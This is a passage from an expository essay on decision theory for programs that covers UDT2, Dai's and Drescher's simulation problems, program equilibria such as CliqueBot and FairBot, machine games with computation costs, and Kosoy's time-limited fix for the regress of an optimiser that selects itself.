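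Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, discussed a milder case in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. In it, someone punches an agent for following a particular decision theory and gives every other agent a million dollars. Oesterheld thought most people would agree that a fair problem should depend on the agent's behaviour, but added that this condition is not enough.

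Problems where the payoff depends on how long the agent thinks are harder to dismiss as unfair than beams and punches, because every real agent takes time to decide, and others can often observe or predict how long.

### Unintentional simulation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Two UDT1 agents with the same code and resources can cooperate, because each can treat the other's output as varying with its own.

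In a January 2011 message, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai gave agent A 10^100 computation steps in which to decide and agent B 3^^^3. One caret is an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two carets repeat the power, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three carets repeat the two-caret operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s. A tower of only four 3s equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while 10^100 has 101 digits.

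B can therefore run A in full using very little of its budget. It may do this without intending to, because UDT1 directs it to work out what follows from its own cooperation and from its own defection, and running A is one way to find out. Once B knows A's output, it assigns that output probability 1 whether it supposes that it cooperates or defects. B then sees no connection between the two choices, so it defects. If A fails to foresee this, it may cooperate and get 0. If A foresees it, A defects too, and both agents get 1 instead of 3.

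Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation. The outcome depends both on B's output and on what B has worked out before it answers. B could not fix the problem by returning "cooperate" at once, because A could then work out B's answer and would defect.

In April 2010, Gary Drescher turned the difficulty into a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but she understands its decision theory and knows how much computing power it has. The agent follows UDT and can simulate her completely. Once it has done so, it knows whether box B is full, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better either way. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, so she leaves B empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent would get $1,000,000 if she could tell that it would take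 only B.

Here the payoff depends on whether a predictor who is a weaker reasoner than the agent can tell from the agent's program what it will do. She can easily predict a program with the rule "take only B". Another program might also take only B, but only after a simulation too long for her to follow, so she might leave box B empty.

A game between a human and a UDT agent has the same structure. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes it to Vladimir Slepnev (2011). Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, so if the human will write n, the agent's best reply is 10 − n. A human who knows this should write 9, which leaves the agent with 1. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get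 nothing whichever number it wrote. An agent that could not simulate the human and was known to always write 5 would get 5.

### Deciding in time and being hard to predict

Dai had already constructed two further cases in an April 2010 message, which he reposted with the first. He was replying to Vladimir Nesov, who wanted to represent the environment as a function of the agent's strategy, without reference to the agent's source code. Dai doubted that this was possible in general.

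In one case, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps. She fills box B only if the simulated agent decides within that time to take B alone. The real agent has 10^200 steps and is not penalised for using them. Suppose two programs both take only B, one after 10^90 steps and the other after 10^150. They compute the same map, but the faster one gets $1,000,000 and the slower one gets nothing. The payoff therefore depends on running time as well as output. An agent that is still thinking after 10^100 steps can no longer get the million, so its best option is to take both boxes for $1,000.

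In the other case, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. She has used 10^100 steps, and every shortcut she could find, to predict the agent's choice, and has put $1,000,000 in every box except the one she predicted. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps but doesn't have her source code. If a program immediately returns box 7, Omega predicts this easily and leaves box 7 empty. Suppose another program also returns box 7, but only after a calculation that uses all the available steps and has no shortcut. If Omega can do no better than guess, she picks box 7 one time in a million, and the program's expected payoff is $999,999.

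No box is better than any other, so comparing input-output maps does not help the agent choose. The payoff depends on how hard the agent's calculation is to predict. Being unpredictable is difficult because the agent's budget exceeds Omega's by only one part in 10^50. Random bits that Omega could not see would solve the problem, but Dai's agent has none.

The agent gains by being predictable in Drescher's problem and by being unpredictable in the problem with the million boxes. Dai was not sure that UDT1 fails in all these cases for the same reason. UDT1 seems to think for too long in both Drescher's problem and the 10^100-step simulation problem, but he acknowledged that the resemblance might be superficial.

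### UDT2

Dai's proposal for these problems, UDT2, makes two changes. The agent chooses among the programs it could turn itself into, instead of among outputs or maps, and it takes into account the consequences of the time it spends deciding. Dai's message gives independent reasons for both changes. An agent needs the first to improve itself and the second to use its computing resources efficiently.

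He sketched one way to do this. After the agent S receives input X, its mathematical intuition runs continuously and refines its estimates. At intervals the agent interrupts it and asks, for every program T, what would follow if "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t" were true, where t is the end of the interruption. The agent then picks the T with the highest expected utility and runs it on X. One candidate amounts to continuing to think and asking again later.

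For a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, Dai suggested that both agents turn into a program K. K simulates the original A and B and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within some time limit.

Suppose A turns into K. B may still simulate A and find this out, but that no longer gives B a reason to defect, because A has fixed only its program, and the program's output still depends on B. B can prove that if it fails to turn into K in time, A will defect and B will get at most 1. If B does turn into K, both agents cooperate and get 3, so cooperating is B's best response.

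A has only 10^100 steps in which to choose K, run it and let it simulate both agents, so K's time limit must be well below 10^100. B has to turn into K within that limit, even though it has 3^^^3 steps. An agent that chose a program without considering when it had to choose could miss the deadline and lose the benefit.

UDT2 also handles the two-copies problem, provided the agent's mathematical intuition gives the right correlation between the copies. Each copy turns into the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". This is worthwhile if a copy that does so on input 1 makes it more likely that the other does so on input 2, which Dai considered a reasonable assumption. He also saw it as an advantage over UDT1.1 that UDT2 needs no built-in instruction to ignore the input until the end, and he thought this might make UDT2 a better starting point for bargaining problems. But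 under UDT1.1 the copies coordinate because they do the same calculation, whereas a UDT2 agent has to infer that they will coordinate.

Dai believed that UDT2 also solves Drescher's problem and his own two variants, but left out the details. They are easy to fill in for the 10^100-step simulation, where turning into "take only B" before the deadline is worth $1,000,000 and no later option is worth more than $1,000. Drescher's problem is harder because the agent has to turn into "take only B" before it has simulated the predictor, after which taking both boxes will look better. It therefore has to realise in time that further thinking would hurt it, and stop thinking.

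Much of UDT2 is undefined. Dai wrote that it was not entirely clear how to formulate it precisely. The mathematical intuition is as unspecified as it was in UDT1. It has to give the consequences of S becoming T at time t, a supposition that is false for every program and time except one, so the problem of counterpossibles returns. Each interruption is finite, but there are infinitely many programs to consider, and no rule sets how often to interrupt. Nothing picks out one version of K either. If A turns into a version with a limit of 10^80 steps and B into one with a limit of 10^90, each sees that the other has become a different program and defects. In 2011 Dai called UDT2 the most promising approach he knew to some of UDT1's problems. When he reposted the message, he added that he was not very happy with it, but did not say why.

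### Games in which computation has a cost

Game theorists have developed precise versions of some of these ideas. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study games in which each player chooses a Turing machine, an idealised computer program, instead of an action. A machine game specifies

- the players and the machines they may choose,
- the probability of each combination of inputs, t,
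- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a number to a machine running on a given input, such as its running time or the memory it uses,
- a utility u(t, a, c) for each player, where a lists the outputs of all the machines and c their complexities.

Because utility depends on the complexity c as well as the action a, two machines that compute the same map can have different values. Dai's 10^100-step simulation becomes a one-player machine game in which c is the number of steps the player's machine takes. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000 if c is at most 10^100 and nothing if c is larger. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000.

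In one of their examples, a player receives a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer is worth 2 and a wrong one −1,000, but the player can also decline to answer and get 1. A machine that returns a fixed answer loses nothing for its running time. Testing whether the number is prime takes longer and reduces the payoff by 2, so a machine that always answers correctly gets 0. Always answering "composite" has an expected payoff of about −27, because about 3 per cent of odd numbers of this size are prime. The best machine therefore always declines and gets 1.

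For each number taken separately, however, a different machine is best. If the number is prime, the machine that always outputs "prime" earns 2 at no cost, and if it is composite, the machine that always outputs "composite" does the same. Combining the best output for every input would give a map worth 2, but no machine can compute that map at no cost. The frost machine could treat each forecast on its own because the value of a map was a sum of separate terms. When computation has a cost, the inputs can't be treated separately, because one program has to handle them all.

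Halpern and Pass also show that a machine game may have no Nash equilibrium, a choice for each player such that no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium only because players can randomise without penalty. Suppose instead that a player loses 1 unit of utility for using a machine that always plays the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. A player who randomises could do at least as well in the game by always playing the best move against the opponent's machine, and would lose 1 unit less. So neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could win by switching to another move, so there is no equilibrium.

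An exact equilibrium can fail to exist even without a direct charge for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones are not. A machine that tosses fair coins and stops within T steps can give each move only a probability of the form m/2^T, which is never exactly one third. It can come very close, so there is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by switching machines. Halpern and Pass note in their companion paper, *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), that an exact equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising is free and all the relevant probabilities are computable.

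Charging players for computation can create a better equilibrium. If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. If both use tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, a player's best reply is to do the same until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version, defecting at the end gains 2, discounted by a factor of δ^N in a game of N rounds. With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, the gain is about 0.24, so a charge of 0.25 for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

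In these games, running a machine lowers a player's utility, but finding it does not. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how complex every machine is and which is best, and suggest that this assumption suits players with enough experience. The complexity function can include a penalty for replacing a recommended machine with another, but the definition of equilibrium still compares all the machines without penalty. UDT2 is meant for an agent that has to make this comparison itself as time passes.

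### Programs that read each other

Unlike the machines in these games, the programs in a program game receive each other's source code. Each player submits a program, which returns an action for that player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although similar ideas go back to the 1980s.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. K also makes cooperation depend on which program the other player has become, but it does this for agents that choose their programs while they run, and it adds a deadline.

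Cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), every equilibrium of the original game in fixed actions is also an equilibrium of the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that the players can also reach any other combination of payoffs that is possible with independent strategies and gives each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. The first player then expects 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects if the first submits any other program text, which would leave the first player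 with 1. The theory doesn't determine which of these bargains to choose, and UDT2 has the same gap when picking a version of K.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two slightly different versions, perhaps from different communities of programmers, would defect against each other. An extra space is enough to cause this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports similar trouble in a 2013 tournament, where analysing the opponent's program was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored its code. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalled that some entries in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's text, and he thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

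Proofs can make cooperation more robust. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this, so it can prove P, and both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the argument still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a sufficient length. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.

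Oesterheld (2019) instead proposes a program that simulates its opponent. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so his program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating, which takes 19 simulations on average if ε = 0.05. Both programs then cooperate and get 3 each. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average, or 1.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

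With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε this is more than one, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets the number of levels of simulation in advance, and every simulated program runs at a lower level than the one that started it. The programs can then achieve essentially all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation cannot achieve all of them.

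These simulating programs respond identically to any two opponents that behave alike. Early work on program games used programs that respond to an opponent's exact text, and researchers have since tried to make programs respond only to behaviour. This suggests that many cases in which the text matters could be avoided by writing the other programs differently. Dependence on running time is harder to remove. In Cooper and colleagues' theory, simulation does not reduce payoffs, and payoffs are undefined when the programs fail to halt. Machine games include a payoff penalty for computation but no mutual inspection. Dai's problem with agents A and B involves both, and its agents must also choose their programs while others may already be simulating them.

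### A predictor that draws a program at random

All these cases assume that an agent knows which other computations depend on its choice. The LessWrong post *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* challenges that assumption. The problem uses a huge but finite set of programs, each of which answers either "take one box" or "take both" within a fixed number of steps. Omega draws a program a from the set uniformly at random and runs it with a's position in a list of the set as both of its inputs. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if a takes one box. The player is a program b from the same set, which receives its own number and a's and keeps the money in whatever it takes. What should b do if the two numbers are equal?

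From inside b, this looks like Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Omega has run the same code on the same input, so taking only box B seems to be worth $1,000,000 and taking both boxes $1,000.

A programmer who is writing b sees it differently. Suppose she is choosing between p1, which takes one box when the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise, and p2, which always takes both. Her choice doesn't affect which program Omega draws. If Omega draws p1, box B is full. With p1 as the player, the numbers are equal, so it takes only B and gets $1,000,000. With p2 as the player, the numbers differ, and it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If Omega draws anything else, p1 and p2 get the same amount. So writing p2 is better, but only by $1,000 divided by the number of programs in the set.

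One commenter worked out the smallest case, where the set contains only b and a program c that does the opposite of b when the numbers are equal. Both take two boxes when the numbers differ.

| What b does on equal numbers | Omega draws b | Omega draws c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

If b takes one box, c takes both, and if b takes both, c takes one. Whatever b does, exactly one of the two programs fills box B, so b gains nothing by being that one. Another commenter made the same argument for the full set of programs, where each has an "evil twin" that cancels its effect on the chance that the box is full.

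The difficulty is deciding what else changes when we suppose that b takes one box. If every other program's answer stays the same, the set contains one more program that fills the box, and taking one box looks better. But the set was fixed before b began to run. If c works by running b and reversing its answer, changing b's answer also changes c's, and the advantage disappears. An agent would take one box if its mathematical intuition traced only the first effect, and both boxes if it also traced the second.

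It is also unclear how many of the drawn programs b's choice could fix. Many programs in the set compute the same map as b with different text. If b's choice fixed the map's output, b would seem to control all of these programs, including those written for quite different reasons. If it fixed only the output of b's exact text, b would control a single program in an enormous set.

Several commenters thought the puzzle was less deep than it looks. One argued that it mixes two problems, because Omega's program gives her no information about b before the draw, but once b has determined that the numbers are equal, Omega has in effect become a perfect predictor. Another objected that the sum at stake is unimaginably small, and a third pointed out that some programs would run out of time before comparing the two numbers. The author accepted the last point and suggested giving each program only the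 result of the comparison.

UDT1.1 gives the same answer as the programmer if the agent treats the draw as independent of its choice. Kosoy's equation (4) gives that answer more directly, because no text the precursor writes can change how many programs in Omega's set take one box.

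## The regress when the best program is the optimisation itself

Kosoy's equation (4) directs an agent to find the best program and run it on the input it has received. Let S be a program that does this. Suppose its search takes c steps, where c is greater than zero, and ends by selecting S itself. If a run of S takes t steps in total, then

t = c + t,

because the run consists of the search followed by another run of S. No finite t satisfies this equation. The search in equation (4) doesn't depend on the input or on the time, so the second run makes the same search and the same selection as the first. After n searches, S has used nc steps and returned nothing.

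Storing the result of the first search doesn't help. If later runs look up the stored selection in a single step, their running time must satisfy t = 1 + t, which is just as impossible. Removing S from the list of candidates doesn't help either. Let S′ be S with an extra instruction that does nothing. If S selects S′ and S′ selects S, each search leads to the other and neither program ever answers. The agent would have to remove every program that does the same job as S, and no general method can recognise them all.

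A search with perfect foresight would never select S, but an agent with limited computing power might. If S selects some other program π, it returns whatever π returns, so the two are equally good as long as only their outputs matter. But if S breaks this tie in its own favour, it never answers, and it is worth no more than any other program that runs forever. An agent that has to rely on estimates could miss this and rank S first, on the grounds that S finds the best program and imitates it, so no candidate can be better, but that argument holds only if S selects a program other than itself.

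### Running a program and evaluating it

Selecting S does not by itself cause a loop. S is a finite text, and a precursor can write it into a robot and stop. The loop begins when S runs the program it has selected.

A second loop can arise earlier, during the search, if the agent evaluates candidates by running them. Suppose S is one of the candidates and the others take d steps to evaluate. The search then takes at least d steps plus the c steps of a full run of S. But a full run of S begins with the same search, so c is at least d + c, which is impossible if c is finite and d is above zero. The first loop requires S to win the comparison, but here the search never finishes even if S would have come last. An agent can avoid this loop by limiting the time for each evaluation, or by estimating a candidate's value without running it.

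A forum post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, uses this loop to explain how causal and updateless agents differ. It divides an agent into three parts. The simulator tries to find a program's output by running it for up to L steps. The correlator looks for proofs that two programs give the same output because their source code has the same structure. The executive divides the work between them. An agent with only a simulator can't learn the output of its own copy, however large L is, because the simulated copy starts simulating too. It therefore treats the copy's output as an unknown that its own choice doesn't affect, and defects against the copy in the prisoner's dilemma. A correlator can prove that the two outputs are equal without computing them.

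Even when every program has a deadline, any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves this for programs that answer yes or no, where failing to answer by the deadline counts as no. The proof adds a deadline to Turing's halting argument. If a general predictor were always fast enough, a program could run it on its own text and return the opposite answer, so the prediction would be wrong.

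This result limits general methods. An agent may still be able to predict a particular simple program quickly, and an agent with a little more time can predict a weaker agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) states that a program taking only n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program limited to n² steps.

### The optimisation has a short description

The regress matters because, in any finite, computable problem, some optimisation is among the best programs and is barely longer than the problem's description.

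The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, compared the complexity of an environment μ with that of the simplest policy that earns the most reward in it over t rounds. He showed that

K(simplest best policy) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + a constant,

where the constant doesn't depend on the environment or the number of rounds. To prove this, he described a program that contains the shortest description of the environment, simulates it with every possible sequence of actions for t rounds, and keeps whatever earns the most. The instructions for doing this have a fixed length. The term K(t) is the cost of writing down the number of rounds, which is small: a million takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. *Jelly Bean World* (2020), which describes a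 testbed for learning agents, gives a similar proof with a program that looks ahead to a sufficiently distant horizon.

Let B be the search program described earlier, which tries every input-output map in the world-program and applies the best. B gives the same kind of bound when the environment responds to the whole map. It is slow but doesn't loop, because it selects a table, and reading an entry from a table doesn't start another search. S, which searches among programs, needs instructions of about the same length, so a list of candidates long enough to include B will probably include programs like S too. An argument that B must be the best also seems to apply to them.

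The bound holds in only one direction. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an environment that produces a patternless stream of observations and rewards an agent for repeating each one. The environment is complex, and so is the list of correct actions, but the policy "repeat what you see" is very short.

The bound also depends on the problem being finite and computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) considers agents that know their environment, when both the environment's probabilities and the agent's discounting of future rewards are computable. If the environment never stops producing inputs, then for any chosen margin, some program computes a policy whose value is within that margin of the best. For an exactly optimal policy, a program can only produce a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, and it may never be possible to confirm that it has stopped. This is because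 two actions whose values match to every decimal place calculated so far may still differ at the next one.

B therefore has enough information to find the best map and lacks only the time. Hernández-Orallo points out that his bound no longer holds if running time counts towards complexity. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet working out that move from the rules alone is difficult. *From Grind to Grasp* defines the computational depth of an object as the least work needed to produce it from a nearly shortest description. A table of results for chess endgames with few pieces has a short description but great depth. An agent without time for that much work needs a longer program that already contains part of the answer.

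An example in the same work illustrates the trade-off between stored bits and search time. Suppose a program accepts exactly one string of 60 bits, and an agent looks for it by testing strings in order. If the right string comes last, the agent needs 2^60 tests, which take 36 years at a billion tests per second. If it has the first 30 bits, it needs 2^30 tests, which take about a second, and if it has all 60, it needs one. Each stored bit halves the number of tests, so an agent that can run w tests has to start with 60 − ⌊log₂w⌋ bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A cleverer search procedure might need fewer tests or fewer stored bits.

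### Programs that use their own text

A program can contain, print and examine its own text without any risk of looping, as the quining technique in the first section showed, so the regress is no reason to avoid all self-reference. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, generalises the technique to any calculation that uses a program's text.

Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the theorem as follows. Let p be any program with two inputs, the first of which is a program text. Then there is a program p\* with one input such that, for every input d,

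p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

So p\*, given d, does what p does when given the text of p\* and d. If p ignores d and returns its first input, then p\* returns its own text. If p returns 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, then p\* returns 1 when d is its own text and 0 otherwise.

The proof needs an operation FIX that takes the text of a two-input program q and a value a, and writes a one-input program that runs q with its first input set to a. FIX only edits text and runs nothing. Let r be a program with r(q, d) = p(FIX(q, q), d), and let p\* be FIX(r, r). Then

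p\*(d) = r(r, d) = p(FIX(r, r), d) = p(p\*, d).

The first step follows from the definition of FIX, the second from the definition of r, and the third from the definition of p\*. This construction doesn't require any program to run itself. Jones describes a version in a language without loops or tests, where p\* assembles its own text in the same number of steps for every input.

Printing and running differ in the same way when several programs are involved. Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, studies programs that output other programs and notes that there are cycles of every length. For instance, one program may print a second, which prints the first. Each stops after printing, whereas neither would stop if each ran the other.

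Kleene's theorem also produces the program that causes the regress. If p searches for c steps and then runs its first input on d, the corresponding p\* searches for c steps and then runs p\* on d, so it never halts. The theorem guarantees that a self-referring program exists, but not that it halts, because the equation counts two calculations as equal if neither finishes.

Hartley Rogers's version of the theorem shows why comparing input-output maps does not reveal the regress. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) states it this way: for every computable method of turning programs into programs, some program computes the same function as its altered version, although their texts may differ. If the method adds c idle steps at the start of each program, every altered version computes the same function as the original but takes c steps longer if it halts. An input-output map has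 no running time, so "S computes the map of the program it selected" is consistent even when S selected itself, and the contradiction appears only when steps are counted.

A program can run itself and still halt if something gets smaller each time. To calculate the factorial of n, a program can multiply n by the result of running itself on n − 1, and return 1 when it reaches zero. It halts after n calls to itself. Jones reports that an early implementation through Kleene's construction did halt, but took exponential time because it nested interpreters n levels deep. Kosoy's repair for equation (4) also works by making something shrink.

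### Kosoy's time limit

In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy gives the successor a time budget of T steps and reserves c of them for the search. The remaining T − c steps are for running the selected program on the input. Let WAIT(π) be the program that does nothing for c steps and then runs π for T − c steps. The revised equation is

(4′) A(x) = π\*(x), where π\* is the program π that maximises E[U() | P() = WAIT(π)].

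The successor spends its first c steps on this maximisation and then runs π\*. From outside it behaves like WAIT(π\*), which waits during those c steps instead of searching and also gives no output until they are over.

The idle period makes the comparison account for the time the search takes. Suppose the frost machine's search lasts until midnight and frost sets in at eleven. If the machine evaluated "always cover" as a program that acts at once, it would expect to save the plants. WAIT("always cover") acts after midnight, so its expected utility includes the frost damage. In Dai's problem with the simulation of 10^100 steps, the agent can use the same device to work out whether a program will meet Omega's deadline.

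A program that follows equation (4′) always stops, even if a candidate would otherwise run forever, because the search ends after c steps and the selected program can run for at most T − c more. The search has to return the best candidate found so far if it runs out of time, and an unfinished π needs a default output, such as covering the plants.

It also follows that a chain of optimisers, each selecting the next, can't go on forever. Let b₀ = T be the first optimiser's budget, b₁ the budget it leaves to the program it selects, and so on. Every search takes at least one step, so each budget is at least one step smaller than the last. Since the budgets are non-negative whole numbers, the chain must end after at most T levels.

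Suppose T is 1,000 and every optimiser spends half its budget on searching. The first leaves 500 steps for the program it selects. If that program is another optimiser, it leaves 250, and the next leaves 125. After ten levels, the remaining budget is 1,000/2^10, or about 0.98 steps, which isn't enough to do anything. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the budget, so with a trillion steps there would be 40. If each program ran inside an interpreter, as in the factorial example, the budgets would shrink faster. At ten real steps for each simulated step, the second optimiser would have 50 steps and the third 2.5.

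For this chain to work, each optimiser has to adjust its search to the time it has left. Suppose S instead always searches for exactly 500 steps. If it selects an exact copy of itself, the copy uses the remaining 500 steps for its own search and has no time to run what it finds. The output is then the default, so an accurate search would assign S no higher value than a program that does nothing. The program B from the section on short descriptions is short enough to be a candidate, but it needs 2^60 evaluations for the frost machine, so it also reaches the deadline without an answer.

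There is little reason to hand the decision to a smaller copy of the same search, because the copy has less time to make the same comparison. But a different kind of optimiser may be well worth selecting. For example, the first search might pick the program "compare the two outputs for tonight's forecast and return the better one", which also optimises, but only for a single input. That is enough if each input can be solved on its own.

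### The price of the repair

During the search, the agent doesn't use the input that has already arrived. Kosoy acknowledges that this seems inefficient, and notes that ordinary UDT with a choice of whole maps has the same problem. If tonight's forecast is 35 degrees, the frost machine could answer at once, but it first has to take c steps to find a program that does well over all sixty forecasts. With the 100-pixel camera, the program has to do well over 2^100 pictures, only one of which the agent has received. The agent can't read the input earlier, since the two copies in Dai's example could coordinate only because both ran the same search.

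The search also has little time to test candidates. If a budget of 1,000 steps is divided equally, the search's 500 steps are enough to run one candidate at full length on one input. To compare several candidates on several inputs, the agent has to estimate what they would do, and Lloyd's result means that no general method can always do this quickly and correctly. The repair therefore guarantees an answer that may not be good.

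Equation (4′) also leaves open how to divide the budget. Suppose the frost machine would find only "always cover" in the first 100 steps, a good temperature threshold by step 500 and an excellent weather simulation by step 990. The threshold is then the best of the three, because the simulation would have only ten steps left to run. But this information isn't available before the search, and finding the best value of c is another optimisation that takes time. Kosoy avoids a new regress by having someone set the division in advance.

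The same question arises in *Predictable Exploration*, a post about a closely related method. The method uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the results to choose a policy for responding to the results of a much longer run. The post calls this approach "hackish" and expresses hope that the first run will be long enough for a sensible choice. It also considers adding more stages, in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide, but someone still has to specify the earliest stage that should have any power.

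A longer search isn't always better, even if the agent loses nothing by taking more time. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that an agent can handle Drescher's problem, in which it is able to simulate the predictor, by choosing its policy at an early stage of reasoning. At that stage it hasn't simulated the predictor yet, so it can still believe that her prediction depends on the policy it chooses. Suppose the simulation takes 300 steps. After a search of 100 steps, the agent might select "take only B", whereas after 500 steps it could find out what is in the box and then prefer to take both. So the best value of c may depend on the other agents in the problem as well as on how hard the agent's own search is.

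### A successor stronger than its precursor

In the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*, Dai objects that a strong successor can run its precursor. This objection also applies to equation (4′). Suppose the precursor P needs a million steps to write its successor A, which has a search budget of a billion steps. A then has time to run P and find that P wrote A. For every candidate π, the equation uses the expected utility if P had written WAIT(π), a condition that A has already found to be false.

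Ordinary probability theory gives no answer here. To find the expected utility given that a statement is true, one adds up the utilities of the cases in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities, and divides by the statement's probability. If that probability is zero, the result is 0/0. Classical logic gives contradictory answers, because a false statement implies everything. A could prove that if P had written "always cover", utility would have been a billion, and also that it would have been minus a billion.

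An agent's knowledge of its own action causes the same trouble. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this knowledge is especially hard to avoid in standard Bayesian models, which assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that also knows its own source code should then know what it will do. Realistic agents are not logically omniscient, but they may have the problem anyway. A clear example is a strong successor of a weak precursor, which can learn its own action just by running a program it has time to run.

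Kosoy replies that the successor should evaluate the expectation with only the precursor's computing power. This works because the precursor couldn't have simulated itself. A complete simulation would have contained another, and so on, which leads again to the impossible equation t = c + t. At the precursor's level of analysis, "P wrote WAIT(π)" can therefore have a probability above zero for many candidates, and the division makes sense.

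She compared this with logical counterfactual mugging, which replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that could not calculate the digit at first may be able to do so by the time the predictor asks for money. To pay, it must keep giving weight to the possibility that the digit was different, even after a calculation has ruled that out. Kosoy expected any treatment of logical uncertainty that solves this problem to work for strong successors too.

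Under her proposal, the successor can still use its additional power to compare more candidates and, in equation (4′), to run the selected program for longer. The second use is more valuable. A precursor that couldn't simulate tonight's weather might still judge that a program that simulates it before deciding would do better than a fixed threshold. The successor can select that program using the precursor's estimate and run it at full power.

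When the candidates differ in quality, a larger search with the same rough estimates finds better programs, but it also finds more programs that only look better at the precursor's level of analysis. If all the candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 32 too high on average among a thousand candidates and about 49 too high among a million.

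The proposal also requires the successor to know how much computing power its precursor had. This may be recorded if the precursor was a program, but there is no obvious figure for a human programmer. The proposal also relies on an expectation that Kosoy left undefined. Manfred had objected that equation (4′) doesn't address the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, which say what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Kosoy called the proposal a possible solution and wrote that she needed to think about it more.

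Dai raised the difficulty again in the same discussion, using the example of two AI systems from different civilisations that meet in space. Each can build weapons or refrain, with payoffs like the prisoner's dilemma. If both follow Kosoy's theory, whether the human-built system refrains depends on how strong a correlation it assigns between its designer's choice and the alien designer's. Dai thought this made sense, provided someone first solves the problem of a system that simulates its designer and so already knows what the designer chose.

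## Other ways to end the regress of deciding how to decide

Kosoy's agent relies on someone to divide its time budget in advance. Long before anyone proposed that agents choose among programs, economists and philosophers were asking how much to deliberate. This question belongs to the theory of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one with realistic information and computing capacity.

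Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1954. He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that this led to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he gave the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π, who would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected-utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

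### How the regress arises

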